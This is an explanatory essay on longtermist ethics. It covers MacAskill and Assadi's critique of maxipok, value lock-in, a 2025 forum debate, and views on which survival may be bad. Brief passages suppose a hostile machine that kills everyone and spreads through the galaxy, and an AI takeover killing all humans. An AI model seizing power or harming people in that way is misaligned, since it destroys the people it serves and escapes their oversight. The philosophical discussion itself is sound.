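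A civilisation that survives could still be wrong about what makes a life good. A universe of hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, would delight a hedonist but seem an almost total loss to someone who thinks a good life requires friendship and knowledge. That person would prefer a civilisation of artists and explorers, which the hedonist would consider a huge waste of resources. No choice is safe on both views, and the same problem arises over how many people there should be, whether digital minds may be owned or may vote, and whether settlers should use other star systems or leave them as nature reserves.

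Many societies have made such mistakes before, practising slavery or subjugating women, often without seeing anything wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill think we are making a mistake as serious now, because factory farming gives tens of billions of animals miserable lives each year and may cancel out most or all of the gains in human welfare over recent centuries.

They also offer a toy model in which the value of a future is the product of several independent scores, perhaps for happiness, freedom and variety, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Because the scores are multiplied, a single score near zero makes the whole future nearly worthless, however high the others are. With five scores, the average future is worth 0.03, while one better than 99.9% of the others is worth 0.48. Only about one future in 65 is at least half as good as that one.

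The result depends on the assumption that the five scores are independent. A society that reasons carefully about animals will probably reason carefully about digital minds too. If the five scores always rose and fell together, the average value would be 0.17, and about 13% of futures would be at least half as good as one that beats 99.9% of the others. Some moral views also give no reason to multiply the scores. A hedonist has only one score, and for someone who adds up separate goods, losing all variety would not reduce the value of the other goods.

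A future could also fall short by being too small. About 20 billion galaxies are within our influence, so if value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well, a perfect civilisation confined to the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value.

Someone who finds that absurd may say that value has an upper limit, which a galaxy of happy people would nearly reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill answer that this depends on what the limit applies to. If it applies to the whole universe, which may contain vast numbers of other civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range even a flattening curve is almost straight, so scale matters as much as before. If the limit applies only to humanity's contribution, and we count good and bad things separately, devoting a very small share of resources to something bad could cancel most of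 the good. A near-best future becomes easy to reach only if humanity's contribution has a fairly low limit and we subtract the bad from the good before applying it. They think that view has serious problems.

A future that reaches only a tiny share of its potential need not resemble the empty galaxies critics fear. A contributor to *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best could still be far better than the present, and that all its joy would be real. By MacAskill's measure, this wonderful but wasteful future would score almost the same as a universe of titanium cubes, which would contain nothing good.

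A good future could also be a narrow target and still be likely. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* compares the problem to flight. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet many aeroplanes exist because engineers aim to build them. The chance of a good future therefore depends on whether future people will aim at what is good, and whether enough of them will agree about what that is.

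### When a safer world would be a worse one

Maxipok would still be good advice if almost every future were either excellent or nearly worthless, because there would then be little to gain except by moving from one group to the other. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this assumption Dichotomy, and MacAskill and Assadi reject it. They separate the two effects that an action can have. If P is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, K is the expected value of the future when we do, *x* is the action and *b* is doing nothing useful, then the gain from the action is

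(P*ₓ* − P*_b*) × K*_b* + P*ₓ* × (K*ₓ* − K*_b*)

The part before the plus sign comes from making catastrophe less likely, and the rest from making the surviving future better or worse.

In their example, small terrorist groups have gained weapons that could kill everyone, creating a 1% chance of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the danger, but it would also lock in some authoritarian control and make civilisation 5% worse for ever. If the freer future is worth 1, the government adds 0.01 in safety and takes away 0.05 in quality, a net loss of 0.04. Under maxipok, the government is still the right choice, because a 5% loss isn't drastic.

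The example works only if the danger passes. If a 1% risk returned every century for six centuries, the freer world would have about a 94% chance of surviving them, less than the 95% of value that the government preserves. Someone who expects a long period of danger could therefore accept the arithmetic and still choose the government. A regime much worse than the one in the example would itself count as an existential catastrophe, and someone applying maxipok would weigh it as one.

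Bostrom has suggested that Dichotomy might be roughly true because many civilisations that start well enough might gradually approach the best possible state. MacAskill and Assadi reply that a permanent dictator could discover what is good and not care, or could avoid hearing any argument that might change his mind. Another argument is that the very rich run out of selfish things to buy, so even if they have only a weak wish to do good, they might devote most of the galaxy's resources to it. But some selfish wishes have no limit, such as the wish to own more stars than anyone else. People's moral wishes may also be mistaken, and they might, for example, use the resources to build endless temples to a favoured god.

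Dichotomy would also follow if the best use of resources were thousands of times better than ordinary good uses, so that any civilisation that missed it would achieve almost nothing by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi suggest testing this idea by imagining a choice between ten years as good as the best moments of your life and three days of the best experience possible followed by almost ten years that are neither good nor bad. If the best possible experience were well over a thousand times better than your own best, you should take the three days. They think the ten good years are preferable, or at least not clearly worse, but they allow that we may be failing to imagine how good experience could be, since we did not evolve to be as happy as possible.

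Even if the best use were that much better, the future might still have an intermediate value, because different groups could divide up space. If the people who want the best use control 30% of it and the rest produce little of value, the future achieves roughly 30% of its potential. Raising their share to 31% would be an enormous gain, achieved without preventing a catastrophe.

A commenter on the forum post *Against Maxipok* made the fair objection that Bostrom offered a rule of thumb, which can't be false, only more or less useful than its rivals. MacAskill and Assadi want people to prevent bad arrangements from becoming permanent and to improve any that do. That covers more of what matters, but success is much harder to judge. People can roughly count nuclear warheads, but they have no comparable measure of the quality of a constitution that may last a million years.

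### Correcting mistakes later

The best practical argument for putting survival first is that extinction is irreversible, while people who survive can notice their mistakes and correct them. Slavery lasted for thousands of years, but most societies eventually abolished it. Work on surviving the next hundred years can't be postponed, so it should come first if work on values would be just as effective afterwards.

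Making the future better can't wait if mistakes are about to become permanent. MacAskill and Assadi think this is at least as likely this century as extinction. An AI system assigned to enforce a constitution could keep its goals from drifting by checking its copies against one another, as Shulman's probes could. Hanson expects settlers to be able to defend their stars, in which case they could also keep their values for as long as they held the territory. Even a short-lived regime could have a lasting effect. A dictator who secured ten years in power might use them to secure twenty more, and by the end might have an AI system that could enforce a constitution in the same way.

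Many of the proposed remedies would keep options open. For example, treaties about space or digital minds could expire unless governments renewed them, and governments could agree to a temporary ban on claiming resources beyond the Solar System. Someone who trusts survivors to correct their mistakes should also want these measures, because they protect survivors' ability to do so. MacAskill's near-term aim, which he calls viatopia, would also suit people on either side of the dispute. It is a society with very little existential risk, many moral views and most futures still possible.

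A more extreme defence of survival is that the effects of everything except extinction fade over millions of years, even those of dictatorships and world wars. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that this supports maximising the chance that the civilisation humans began continues in some form, which is different from maxipok. A hostile machine that killed everyone and spread through the galaxy would count as a continuation, so on this view it would hardly matter in the long run whether the machine made titanium cubes. Anyone who thinks it would matter has to believe that some things besides extinction have lasting effects.

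### The 2025 debate week

From 17 to 23 March 2025, users of the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good, debated this choice. According to *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025), the statement was that extra effort is better spent on lowering the chance of "our extinction" than on "increasing the value of futures where we survive". "Our" meant all intelligent life that began on Earth, including machines. According to *Announcing*, users placed their avatars on a line from "strong disagree" to "strong agree" and could attach a comment.

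The poll's voters already used the forum, noticed the banner that week and wanted to take part. They also voted in public, which may have led some to follow the majority. Their votes are therefore weak evidence of what philosophers or the public think. Mannison's objection to surveys about the last man also applies, since even a large majority could be wrong.

The meaning of a vote is also unclear. The commenter Riche cites a clarification from MacAskill that the choice was between extinction risks and the risk that AI has the wrong goals, both of which are existential risks. A machine takeover that killed every human would still leave intelligent life, so work to prevent it counted as improving the future in the vote, although it counts as survival in MacAskill's formula. A person who wanted above all to prevent existential catastrophe could therefore have voted against putting extinction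 first. One voter in the *Discussion thread* reasoned similarly, saying that AI deserved the most attention and that extinction of all intelligence was mainly a danger from future wars.

The same ambiguity affects the argument about what is achievable. Riche quotes a participant who thought it much harder to improve the future than to reduce existential risk, because long-term trajectories are complex, evidence is lacking and few interventions are reliably good. The participant gave biosecurity and AI safety as examples of more promising work. But under the definitions used in *Existential Choices Debate Week*, most AI safety work counted as improving the future. One contributor noticed that people kept asking what anyone could do to make the future better. For many of them, the answer may have been work, such as AI safety, that they had classed as helping humanity survive.

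Some forum users disliked the exercise. In *jackva's quick takes*, jackva thought that few projects can be sorted into those that make survival likelier and those that make the future better, so settling the question would change little. jackva also thought that publicly weighing extinction against other goals would alienate people who might otherwise help.

### Whether survival is good in expectation

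Multiplying S by F favours survival only if F is positive. If the average surviving future would be worse than nothing, every safety improvement that makes survival more likely does expected harm.

Mogensen asks what would be so bad about extinction apart from the deaths. Billions of people will also die if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too young, so the difference seems to be that others will live after them. On the total view, those later lives matter because they add welfare. But on views that give no weight to creating new people, their absence isn't a loss to anyone. The page on Narveson's *On the survival of mankind* (1983) describes similar results for theories that base morality on contracts or rights, because people who never exist can't sign a contract or have a right to be born.

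Bostrom works out that if only people who exist anyway count, sudden extinction in 2003 would have taken about 40 years of life from each of six billion people. That is terrible, but comparable to poverty and disease. The stakes become astronomical again only if some people alive today might live long enough to benefit from space settlement. A 1% chance of living for a billion years is worth ten million years in expectation, if each year counts equally. But those people would have to avoid dying of old age first, so they would have reason to accept some extra risk of catastrophe in exchange for faster medical progress. Bostrom's preference for safety over speed therefore depends on giving weight to people who don't yet exist.

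Such a view also weakens MacAskill's case for improving the distant future. Almost anything that changes the course of history also changes who meets whom and which children they have. A better future would therefore contain mostly different people from a worse one, so hardly anyone would be better off.

The philosopher David Benatar goes further and argues that coming into existence is always a harm. He thinks the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, whereas the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody exists to miss it. A person who is never born avoids all of life's pain without being deprived of its pleasure, so Benatar concludes that not being born is better, however happy the life would have been. He would like humanity to die out by having no more children, but he doesn't conclude that anyone should be killed, because people who already exist usually have an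 interest in carrying on. Critics ask why the absence of pain should count as good when it benefits nobody, if the absence of pleasure doesn't count as bad when it deprives nobody. Benatar answers that the asymmetry explains why we have a duty not to create miserable people but no duty to create happy ones. A simpler explanation could be that our duties are to avoid making victims, which doesn't imply that a happy person was harmed by being born.

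Less sweeping views can also make survival look bad. Some hold that no amount of happiness can make up for sufficiently deep suffering, which almost any large future would contain. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on the weight of suffering*, Mogensen thinks the greatest drawback of one such view is that it appears to favour extinction. The comments reply that the view need not favour extinction all things considered, and that how extinction happened would matter.

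A similar problem arises for anyone who thinks there is a limit to how good the future can be but not to how bad. If one happy solar system nearly reaches that limit, a civilisation that filled all 10²² reachable star systems with agony would be more than 10²² times as bad as the happy one is good. MacAskill and Assadi conclude that even a one-in-10²² chance of such a future would then make humanity's survival bad in expectation. They take this as a reason to doubt that maxipok can be defended by assuming an upper limit on value.

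Some philosophers think we have reasons to preserve humanity that don't depend on adding up future lives. Fanciullo discusses the idea that humanity, with its art and cultures, is valuable for its own sake. On this view, valuing humanity properly involves wanting it to continue unless the lives ahead would be very bad. Samuel Scheffler denies that the goodness of future lives is our only reason to prevent extinction. Someone who accepts such a reason can put survival first without wanting as many people as possible, and regard a happy civilisation that never leaves the Solar System as a success.
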